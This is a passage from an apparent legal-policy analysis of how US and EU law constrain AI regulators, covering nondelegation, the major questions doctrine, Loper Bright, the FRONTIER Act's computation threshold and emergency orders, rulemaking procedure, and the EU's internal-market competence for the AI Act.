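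Congress must give an agency more guidance when the agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a small technical point. Even so, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving too little guidance only twice, both times in 1935. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note on the case of the same name, describes the nondelegation doctrine as "remarkably lax".

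Justice Neil Gorsuch would tighten the limits on what Congress can delegate. In his dissent he called the 1996 statute a "blank check", according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court. In an earlier dissent, in Gundy v. United States (2019), he had argued that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the majority has lost interest in such a change because it now restrains agencies in other ways. The Court requires clear authority for major decisions and no longer defers to agencies about what their statutes mean.

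### Major questions and the tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, a court will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorised it. The statute stays in force, but the agency has less power than it claimed. The Supreme Court first used the name in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), when it rejected a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency to move electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar. The agency had based the plan on a rarely used provision of the Clean Air Act.

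The Court returned to the doctrine in Learning Resources v. Trump (February 2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Six Justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. As the law firm Venable (2026) explains, they agreed that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

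The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the Act was enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

The government argued that the doctrine does not apply to emergency powers or foreign affairs, but Roberts rejected both exceptions. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that he suggested courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress. However, only three Justices supported this part of the opinion, so lower courts do not have to follow it. The dissenters would exempt foreign affairs but apply the doctrine elsewhere.

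Six Justices accept the doctrine for domestic measures, so an agency that required a licence to release a model in the United States would probably have to satisfy it. If the government defended the licence as a way to keep dangerous technology from foreign powers, only three of the six have clearly said that the doctrine would still apply. Another post on Notice & Comment points out that, for a majority of the Justices, an action's significance is not enough to trigger the doctrine. Roberts also stressed in the tariff case that no earlier president had read the 1977 Act this way, and a licence for AI models under an old statute would be just as new.

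### Who decides what a statute means

Under Chevron, a 1984 precedent, US courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" in an energy-efficiency statute could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous, deferred to the Department and upheld the rule. Today, unless the court found that the statute delegated the decision to the Department, it would choose the better definition itself, and the manufacturers would be more likely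 to win.

In her Loper Bright dissent, Justice Kagan listed the rules that will constrain AI development among the things judges would now decide. The Institute for Law & AI's paper argues that she exaggerated, and it is probably right, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term. A court then checks that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned properly, but does not replace the agency's definition with its own.

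### An old statute and a new mandate

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair" business practices and lets the FTC make rules defining them. Suppose Congress passes no AI law, and the FTC uses this power to issue a rule that releasing a frontier model without an FTC licence is unfair.

A developer would gain little by challenging the FTC Act as an unlawful delegation. The Act allows the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Courts have upheld statutes that give agencies far less guidance.

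The developer would do better to challenge the rule. Under the major questions doctrine, the FTC would have to show clear authority to decide which of an industry's most important products may go on sale. The agency has traditionally acted against harmful practices rather than licensing products before sale. Justices who prefer to rely on the text could reach the same result, because a power to prohibit unfair practices does not naturally include a power to require permission for fair ones too.

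After Loper Bright, the FTC could not save the licensing rule by arguing that "unfair" is vague and that its reading is reasonable. It would still have some discretion, because Congress asked it to define unfair practices. For example, it could decide that selling a model without testing for a known fraud risk is unfair. But a court would decide whether that power extends to licensing, and the FTC would probably lose.

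A regulator with an express AI mandate would be in a much stronger position. The FRONTIER Act as introduced defines catastrophic risk, lists what a safety framework must cover and treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable method for weighing, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack, but the bill would almost certainly pass the intelligible-principle test because the Supreme Court has accepted a standard as loose as "generally fair and equitable".

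The major questions doctrine would pose little threat to rules that the bill plainly orders, such as the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It might stop an Under Secretary from using those requirements to claim a larger power, for example by accepting a framework only if the developer promises to release no model without the Under Secretary's approval. That would amount to licensing models, and the bill provides for licensing assessors, not models. The Office of Rep. Trahan also describes the Secretary's emergency orders as the only means by which federal officials may restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk.

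Loper Bright would matter for terms that the Under Secretary has no express power to define. The bill orders the Under Secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, and a court would give those criteria considerable respect. The bill contains no such order for "foundation model", which it defines as a model trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. If a company trained a huge model on biological data and claimed that the model was not designed for generality, a court would decide the question without deferring to the Under Secretary.

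The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, advises Congress to give an AI regulator express power to interpret any ambiguity in its statute and resolve any major question. This would help with ordinary vague terms, but it might not help with a licensing scheme, because general permission to resolve every question is not clear authority for any particular measure. Such a broad grant also raises the nondelegation problem again, and the institute warns that a court could still strike it down on that ground.

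### The European limits

In the EU, the main limit is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows the Parliament and the Council to let the Commission supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The law itself must contain the essential elements and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power.

The Court of Justice explained what "essential" means in a 2012 case about sea patrols. The Council had the power to adopt additional measures on border surveillance, and used it to make rules on when guards could stop, search and seize ships and where they should take people they rescued. The Court annulled the Council's decision, holding that the EU legislature had to make such rules itself because they required political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously affect fundamental rights.

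Congress can usually delegate a major policy choice if it speaks clearly and gives some guidance. European law is stricter here, because the Parliament and the Council cannot delegate an essential choice even in clear terms. The AI Act follows this rule. The Commission may add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas that the Act already names and only if the new uses pose at least as much risk as the listed ones. Only the legislature can change the list of banned uses.

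Another limit applies when the power goes to a body outside the EU's main institutions. In Meroni (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a charge that paid for imported scrap metal. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had left much of the scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. The Court annulled the decision that enforced the charge. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that lets the recipient make economic policy. With such discretion, the recipient's choices would replace those of the institution the treaty made responsible.

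The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, in case C-270/12. An EU regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, in an emergency, to restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion because it had to judge whether markets were in danger. The Court upheld the power. The agency could act only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures were temporary. An EU agency may therefore exercise real judgment if the law sets precise conditions and courts can review the result.

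Meroni does not restrict the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, but it would restrict an independent AI agency if the EU created one. The legislature could probably let such an agency suspend a dangerous model under conditions like those in the short-selling case, but it could not let the agency regulate AI as it thought best.

### Changing the computation threshold

The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both use training computation to set a threshold. Developers can measure it, and can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. More computation usually makes a model more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Both texts therefore allow a regulator to change the threshold.

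Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act to reflect the state of the art. A model above the threshold is only presumed to meet the legal test, which is whether it has "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

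The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, defines a frontier model as a foundation model above 10^26 operations. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary may "increase" this figure by regulation, but no provision allows a decrease. (A print of 22 July gives the figure as "10✖26", which would mean 260 operations and cover practically every model ever trained, but the sponsors' summary has the correct number.)

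The table uses three model sizes to show the difference, the largest of which is hypothetical. The number of operations needed to train a model is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year.

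| Training operations | AI Act, threshold 10^25 | FRONTIER Act, threshold 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 (about DeepSeek-V3) | Not presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can lower the threshold or designate the model. | Not covered. The Under Secretary cannot bring it in. |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | Presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can remove the presumption by raising the threshold. | Not covered. The Under Secretary cannot bring it in. |
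| 3 × 10^26 (hypothetical) | Presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can remove the presumption by raising the threshold. | Covered. The Under Secretary can release it by raising the threshold, for example to 10^27. |

Suppose better training methods give developers the same capabilities for a tenth of the computation. A model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations now needs 3 × 10^25. It is just as dangerous and still exceeds the European threshold, but it falls below the American one. To cover the same models as before, the Under Secretary would have to lower the American threshold to 10^25 operations, and a regulation that did so would be ultra vires.

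The gap would affect large developers as well as newcomers. A large developer's safety framework has to cover its frontier models, and the Secretary's emergency orders apply only to frontier models. If the company trained an efficient model below the threshold, neither would apply to that model.

The bill instructs the Under Secretary to choose the threshold that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". An Under Secretary might cite this instruction as authority to lower the threshold. A court would probably disagree, because the criteria apply to a power to increase the threshold, and the review required every two years is also only about whether "an increase is warranted".

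Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, generally supports the bill but criticises this restriction. He would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold and also cover models that score highly on official tests of dangerous capabilities. He similarly objects to the definition of a "very large" developer, which requires both high revenue and high spending, because a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research before it earned anything. The Under Secretary could raise either amount but could not remove the requirement to meet both.

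The European presumption would also no longer apply to a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, which would need only 3.8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission could lower the threshold to 10^24, but might have good reason not to. If every developer became more efficient, the best models would improve too, and a model at that level would fall further behind them. The American criteria instead concern catastrophic risk, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when better models exist.

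Congress could probably give a regulator the power to lower the American threshold. The bill already contains criteria to guide the choice, and an express power to lower the threshold would answer the major questions objection. Switching the threshold from computation to capabilities would need its own express authority. *Legal Considerations* describes a regulator with a general power to set the "technical conditions" for frontier models who later adds a capability test to catch a new kind of AI. Despite that broad wording, a sceptical court might find that Congress had not clearly authorised the change.

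In the EU, a company might object that the choice of who must comply is an essential element. The Commission has a good answer, because the legislature itself chose to regulate models with the most advanced capabilities, and the threshold only helps to identify them. That answer would fail if the Commission lowered the threshold so far that it covered ordinary models, since it would then no longer reflect the state of the art.

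### Broad powers or detailed statutes

The case for broad delegation rests on how little is known about the risks. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers begin mainly with general principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, under close supervision by regulators and outside experts. Policymakers would then add more specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper argues that detailed rules can soon become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. Kagan argued similarly in her West Virginia dissent that Congress had used broad words in the Clean Air Act because it knew that a rigid law would become obsolete.

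One objection to flexible powers is that they help only if the regulator can use them well. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and therefore urge governments to build regulatory capacity quickly. Until that happens, a regulator with wide discretion may depend on the companies for its understanding of the risks. In the United States, a broadly worded statute is also least reliable when a regulator uses it to do something new and important, because a court may then demand clearer authority.

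Supporters of detailed statutes say that elected representatives should decide who bears costly duties and for what purpose. This is Gorsuch's main concern, and it is also an argument for the one-way threshold in the FRONTIER Act, under which an official could release companies from the law but only Congress could bring new ones under it. Developers also know what to expect from a detailed statute, and a new president cannot repeal it alone.

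However, Congress may not correct a law's details in time. A tenfold gain in efficiency could take dangerous models outside the FRONTIER Act before both chambers voted on a correction. Congress could address this without leaving the whole definition to the Under Secretary. It could keep the current criteria and let the Under Secretary set the threshold between, say, 10^25 and 10^27 operations. Congress would still decide how far the law could reach, and the Under Secretary could respond to a tenfold change in either direction.

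## The procedure a rule must pass through

If Congress let the Under Secretary lower the computation threshold, a letter announcing the new figure would not bind developers until the figure had gone through the procedure for making regulations. Such procedures let the people affected object and let other institutions stop a measure. They also take time, and people often complain that AI develops too fast for them.

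### Three routes to a binding rule

| | Act of Congress | US agency regulation | EU delegated act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steps | Committees consider the bill, both chambers pass the same text, and the President signs it | The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers the important ones and publishes the final text | The Commission consults national experts, adopts the act and waits for objections |
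| Who can stop it | A committee, either chamber, usually 41 of the 100 senators, or the President (unless two-thirds of each chamber override the veto) | The White House office that reviews regulations, or Congress by a resolution that the President signs or both chambers pass over a veto | The European Parliament or the Council |
| Usual time | Months to years; an unfinished bill lapses when the two-year Congress ends | One year to several years | Several months of drafting, then three to six months for objections |

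Committees stop most American bills by never voting on them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the 269-page Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. Eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in another committee, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final text in June 2024. Legislatures can move much faster under pressure. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the final version of the Patriot Act went from introduction to the President's signature in three days, which left members little time to read it.

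The FRONTIER Act would use notice and comment, the ordinary American procedure for making regulations. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and anyone may send in evidence or arguments. The statute sets no minimum period for comments, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days. The agency must then consider the comments and explain the final rule. If the final rule contains something that commenters could not have foreseen, a court may require another round of comments.

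The agency must also answer significant objections. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to cut air pollution from 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five of the nine Justices thought the agency had probably not given an adequate answer.

A White House office reviews significant regulations before an agency proposes them and again before it issues the final text. A major regulation, generally one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, normally cannot take effect for 60 days, so that Congress can consider cancelling it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 regulations in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with the quickest taking about one year.

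An EU delegated act needs fewer approvals. If the Commission wanted to change the AI Act's computation threshold, it would consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for four weeks of public feedback. It would then adopt the act and send it to the Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either can reject the act but not amend it. If both say early that they have no objection, the act can take effect sooner. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

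The Commission uses a different procedure for implementing acts, which set out how to apply a law in practice. It submits a draft to a committee of officials from the member states, and under the AI Act a large enough majority of them can block the draft. The Parliament and the Council may complain that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but neither can veto it.

### Publication

A rule generally has to be published before it can bind the public. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of forbidden articles was in an annex to an EU regulation that the Commission had kept secret. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. Similarly, a US agency that fails to publish something that belongs in the Federal Register cannot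 use it against a person who had no actual and timely notice of it.

Suppose the Commission wanted every developer to test for certain dangerous capabilities, but feared that a public list of the tests would help people misuse the models. If it put the list in a secret annex, the annex would not bind the industry. But it could send a confidential decision to a particular developer, because a decision addressed to one company takes effect when the company receives it.

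Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer as soon as the Secretary of Commerce served it. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones. Outsiders who helped the developer break an order would be bound only if they actually knew of the order.

EU regulations normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and prepares fines under the AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August.

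### Guidance that works as a rule

Agencies can avoid most of this procedure by issuing guidance. The American statute exempts "interpretative rules", which explain how an agency reads the law, and "general statements of policy", which explain how it plans to use its discretion. Guidance is quick to write and correct, and companies often ask for it, but it does not have the force of law.

Suppose a regulation under the FRONTIER Act requires "regular" tests of a model's safeguards, and the Under Secretary then posts a note saying that testing every three months will normally be enough. A developer that tests every four months can still argue that its tests are regular. If the Under Secretary's staff reject every safety framework without quarterly tests and refuse to hear that argument, the note has become a rule in practice.

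American courts consider both the wording of such a document and how the agency treats it. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside guidance on how often factories should monitor their emissions, even though the guidance ended with a standard disclaimer that it created no legal rights or duties. The court did so because the agency's staff and state permit offices were treating the guidance as binding and the agency had never put it through notice and comment.

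The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1997, when it annulled a Commission "communication" on pension funds. The Commission said the text only explained the treaty, but the Court found that it imposed new obligations. But EU guidelines can restrict the body that issues them. In a 2005 cartel case, the Court held that the Commission could not depart from its own guidelines on fines without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that use 10^23 training operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose. A company whose model exceeds that figure may still argue in court that the model falls outside the Act's definition, but the Commission would have trouble applying a stricter test to one company than to its competitors.

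### When a missed step matters

A 1983 EU directive required member states to send the Commission drafts of their technical rules for products and to wait while the Commission and other states checked whether the rules would obstruct trade. The European Court of Justice's *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996) concerned a 1991 decree on burglar alarms that Belgium had not sent to the Commission in draft. CIA Security sued two competitors for saying that its Andromède alarm did not meet Belgian requirements. The competitors counterclaimed for an order to stop CIA Security from selling the alarm because it had no official approval.

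The Court held that national courts must refuse to apply the decree against individuals. The purpose of the directive was to have drafts checked in advance, and the check would work better if states could not enforce rules that had not gone through it. Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had argued that the decree should still apply, because the directive only regulated relations between governments and the Commission and did not mention any penalty for failing to notify. The United Kingdom added that without the decree there would be a gap in the law, which could be serious where safety was at stake. The Court answered that a state with an urgent safety problem could use the directive's emergency procedure.

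The European Court of Justice distinguished an earlier case, Enichem Base (1989), about a directive on waste. That directive also required states to send in drafts, but it set up no procedure for checking them, and new rules could take effect whether or not the Commission agreed. The rules therefore remained valid even if a state missed the notice. Ross's example of the cheese ban raised the same question of whether a missed notice makes a rule invalid, and the Court answered it by looking at what each notice was for.

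In Unilever Italia (2000), Italy submitted its draft law on olive oil labels but passed it during the waiting period. Unilever delivered 648 litres of oil to Central Food, which refused to pay because the labels did not comply with the new law. Italy and Denmark argued that Unilever could not rely on a directive against its customer, because directives cannot impose duties on private parties. The European Court of Justice held that the directive created no duty for Central Food and only required the court in Milan to decide the claim for payment without applying the Italian law.

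A European Commission digest of the case law shows that a later directive, from 2015, also covers national rules that prohibit a service. In *Sportingbet and Internet Opportunity Entertainment*, a 2020 judgment about online gambling, the Court confirmed that states cannot enforce unnotified technical rules against service providers. If a member state banned a kind of online chatbot without notifying the Commission, a developer could ask a national court to ignore the ban, even if the state's parliament had the power to regulate chatbots.

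American courts must take account of "prejudicial error", so a harmless mistake does not invalidate a regulation. In Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania (2020), federal departments had issued interim rules on religious exemptions from the requirement that insurance cover contraception, asked for comments, and then issued final rules. The challengers objected that the departments had never published a document called a "notice of proposed rulemaking". The Supreme Court held that the interim rules had given the public all the information such a notice would contain, so any mistake in the title was harmless.

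A missed deadline is often harmless too. A 1992 statute required the commissioner of Social Security to assign retired coal miners, by 1 October 1993, to companies that would pay for their health care. The commissioner finished late, and the companies argued that the late assignments were void. In Barnhart v. Peabody Coal (2003), the Supreme Court upheld them because Congress had set the date to hurry the commissioner along and had not said that the power to assign miners would expire. This supports treating the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines as norms of conduct.

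### Suspending a model in an emergency

A comment period would be too slow if a model were helping someone build a weapon. The U.S. House bill, as introduced, would let the Secretary issue a provisional order first and justify it afterwards. The order would require only a preliminary determination that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning by explaining in writing why there was no time.

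A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing in time, the order could be issued only after that hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the provisional order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill does not define that phrase, but a court might adopt the fairly low standard used in the rules for suspending federal contractors, which is enough information to support a reasonable belief.

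The timeline below follows a hypothetical order against a very large developer. Each step happens as late as the bill safely allows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −3 | A licensed private assessor concludes that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. |
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order without warning. The developer must comply from the moment of service, on the order's timeline. |
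| 3 | The Secretary sends the order to committees of Congress. |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing. |
| 40 | The Secretary, having held the hearing, decides to uphold the order. |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse. The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington. |
| 54 | The court sets a schedule for the case. The suspension continues unless the court pauses it. |
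| 134 | The final order lapses, unless the Secretary has made a new finding and renewed it for up to 90 days. |
| 224 | A full first renewal lapses. The Secretary may renew again on another new finding. |

Some of these deadlines clearly limit the Secretary's power to act. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in effect, so that power would be gone by day 46. The Secretary could then issue a second provisional order only if the facts had materially changed. The better reading is that a late report to Congress does not affect an order, because the report comes after the order has been validly made. A developer might still object that the bill makes any restriction "not taken in accordance with" its emergency section unenforceable.

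The order could cause a developer large losses before any judge reviewed the evidence. Until the final order, courts could hear only claims that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer. A developer could speed up the process by requesting a hearing on the first day, because a provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on that request. But the Secretary could still take 30 days to decide.

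In Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to stop dangerous mining without a prior hearing, partly because the companies could get a prompt review afterwards. But that statute required the government to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. A developer could reasonably argue that 30 days is too slow for a product that can lose its customers in a week. The government could reply that judging a frontier model takes longer than inspecting a mine, and that an early release might do irreversible harm.

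The bill's provision on technical evidence is also weak. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, which the assessment must then apply. A Secretary who wanted more discretion would therefore have a reason not to publish any.

### Other ways to act quickly

An emergency order applies only to one developer's model. To make an urgent rule for the whole industry, an American agency can use the good-cause exception, which lets it skip notice and comment when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In Biden v. Missouri (2022), the Supreme Court accepted good cause for a rule that required staff at many hospitals and care homes to be vaccinated against Covid-19, because the government had found that a delay into winter would endanger patients. But in Sorenson Communications v. FCC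 (2014), the appeals court in Washington rejected the agency's claim of good cause because it had not shown that its fund for telephone captioning was about to run out of money.

The general pace of AI progress would probably not be good cause for skipping public comment, because the Under Secretary could then skip it for every rule. A newly discovered way of stealing model weights from several companies might be good cause. The Under Secretary could not rely on the 180-day deadline alone, because courts have generally held that a statutory deadline is not enough by itself.

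Congress can also exempt a whole subject from notice and comment, as it did for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips abroad. If that rule rests on the 2018 Act, as the Department's chip controls usually do, the Department did not need to show an emergency to skip notice and comment. The exemption lets the Department issue export controls quickly, but it removes the duty to answer objections and most of the ordinary grounds for challenging a rule in court.

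In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an urgent case, the new implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

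The European test is narrower than the American one in one respect, because the Secretary could suspend a model even if its developer had broken no law. But the American orders expire after fixed periods, while the European provision on urgent measures sets no maximum duration. A provider might also argue that the Commission could not create this measure through an implementing act, which may only fill in the details of the AI Act. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions and that the regulation only sets out when it may impose them.

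### Whether AI moves too fast

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private assessors for AI, says the technology "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (Fathom, 2026). In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support government approval of new models but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for such approvals.

The regulation on evaluations and fines gives some evidence of how long the procedure takes. *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 2 December 2025 that the Commission was drafting the regulation and that national officials would discuss it on 15 December. A public consultation followed (Digital Watch, *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*). The Commission adopted the text on 20 July 2026, 230 days after the first report. Neither the Parliament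 nor the Council could veto it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, 251 days after that report and eight days after the Commission's power to fine began.

The Commission had known since 2024 when its power to fine would begin, so the timetable does not show how fast it could have worked. The delay also did little harm to the content, because a rule that gives companies 21 days to reply is as useful for next year's models as for this year's, whereas a computation threshold or a list of required tests could be out of date after 251 days.

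Under the FRONTIER Act, a new office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of assessors and what counts as a major change to a model. The White House office may take up to 90 days to review a significant regulation, so full reviews of both the proposal and the final text could use up the whole period, leaving no time for public comment. With quick reviews and a 45-day comment period, the Under Secretary might meet the deadline, but the rules would get much less scrutiny than usual. The first safety frameworks would not be due until a year after enactment, so developers would still have some time to prepare if the rules came two or three months late.

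Freedman's claim is therefore fair for detailed technical rules, but not for orders to a single company. The Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 with one letter and reversed itself within three weeks, while the Commission's regulation was still awaiting adoption. Fathom sees a gap between rules and orders in the July bill, and wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time but could not suspend its model, and the Secretary could suspend it only in an emergency.

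## What the rules may cover, and which level of government may decide

A regulation can be void because of what it covers, even if the right office issued it by the right procedure. Substantive competence limits what subjects a rule may cover, which persons it may bind and, usually, where it applies. A French law, for example, normally governs what people do in France.

Constitutional rights limit a legislature too. The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law", and a federal statute that unlawfully restricts speech is not binding. But few rights bar all legislation on a subject. A government can usually restrict speech or property if it has a good enough reason, and the courts decide whether it does.

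The same limits divide power between levels of government. In the EU, the division depends on which powers the member states have given to the common institutions. In the United States, it depends on which powers the Constitution gives to Congress and how much room federal law leaves to the states.

### Why the AI Act is an internal-market law

The EU has only the powers that its member states conferred on it in the treaties, and Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union leaves everything else to the states. No treaty article gives the EU a power over artificial intelligence. The legislature therefore based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. (Another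 article, on data protection, supports the Act's limits on police use of face recognition and similar techniques.)

A developer might argue that the EU used its internal-market power, which is a power over trade, to make safety rules against catastrophic accidents. The leading case on that argument is the first Tobacco Advertising judgment, from October 2000. A 1998 directive had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products in the EU. Germany, which had voted against the directive, argued that the ban was a public health measure, and the treaty expressly ruled out harmonising national laws to protect health. The Court of Justice annulled the whole directive.

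The Court held that the internal-market article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for trade between member states. It must remove actual obstacles to trade, prevent obstacles that are likely to arise, or remove appreciable distortions of competition. Differences between national laws are not enough, nor is an abstract risk that those differences will obstruct trade or distort competition.

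Most of the directive failed this test. A ban on tobacco advertising in newspapers might have met it, because newspapers cross borders and national bans could stop that trade. But the directive also banned advertising on posters, parasols and café ashtrays, and this did nothing to help trade in those products. It also let member states impose stricter rules, so a product that complied with the directive still had no right to circulate freely.

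The Court accepted that public health may be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices, provided the measure meets the conditions of the internal-market article. Safety can be a decisive factor in an AI law on the same condition.

### Applying the test to frontier models

A developer offers the same frontier model over the internet in all 27 EU member states at once. If France required a government test before release and Ireland required none, the developer would have to keep the model out of France or delay its release everywhere. This would be the same kind of obstacle to trade as in the newspaper example. The EU could act before France passed such a law, but it had to show that laws of this sort were likely.

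In 2024 there was fairly little evidence for the prediction that member states would write different AI rules. The Act's third recital, part of its preamble, mentions that some had already explored national rules, but this is the legislature's own account. American experience since then makes the prediction look sensible, because US states share a market and evidently do write different rules when nobody stops them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast.

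The AI Act also protects free movement better than the tobacco directive did. Its first recital bars member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. A developer that complies with the Act can therefore resist a national law that adds to the Act's duties.

An EU rule's link to the market is weakest when it covers models that are never placed on the market, such as a dangerous model that a company trains in Europe and uses only for its own research. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model on the market, and a recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the EU banned all training runs above 10^27 operations, whatever the model's intended use, it could argue that separate national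 bans would push developers from one member state to another and distort competition. A challenger would answer that the EU ban, like the ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays, does not make it easier to sell anything.

The EU would have a fair chance of winning even that case, because the Court has been generous to the EU legislature since 2000. In 2004 it upheld a ban on selling snus, a moist tobacco that users put under the lip, in every member state except Sweden, because national laws on snus already differed and were likely to keep differing. In 2006 it upheld a narrower tobacco advertising directive that covered the press, radio, the internet and sponsorship of cross-border events. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill complained in 2011 that the case law had become a "drafting guide", which let the legislature pass almost anything if it recited the right phrases about obstacles to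 trade and distortions of competition. The AI Act's duties on models sold across the EU are well within what the Court has allowed.

### Military uses and developers abroad

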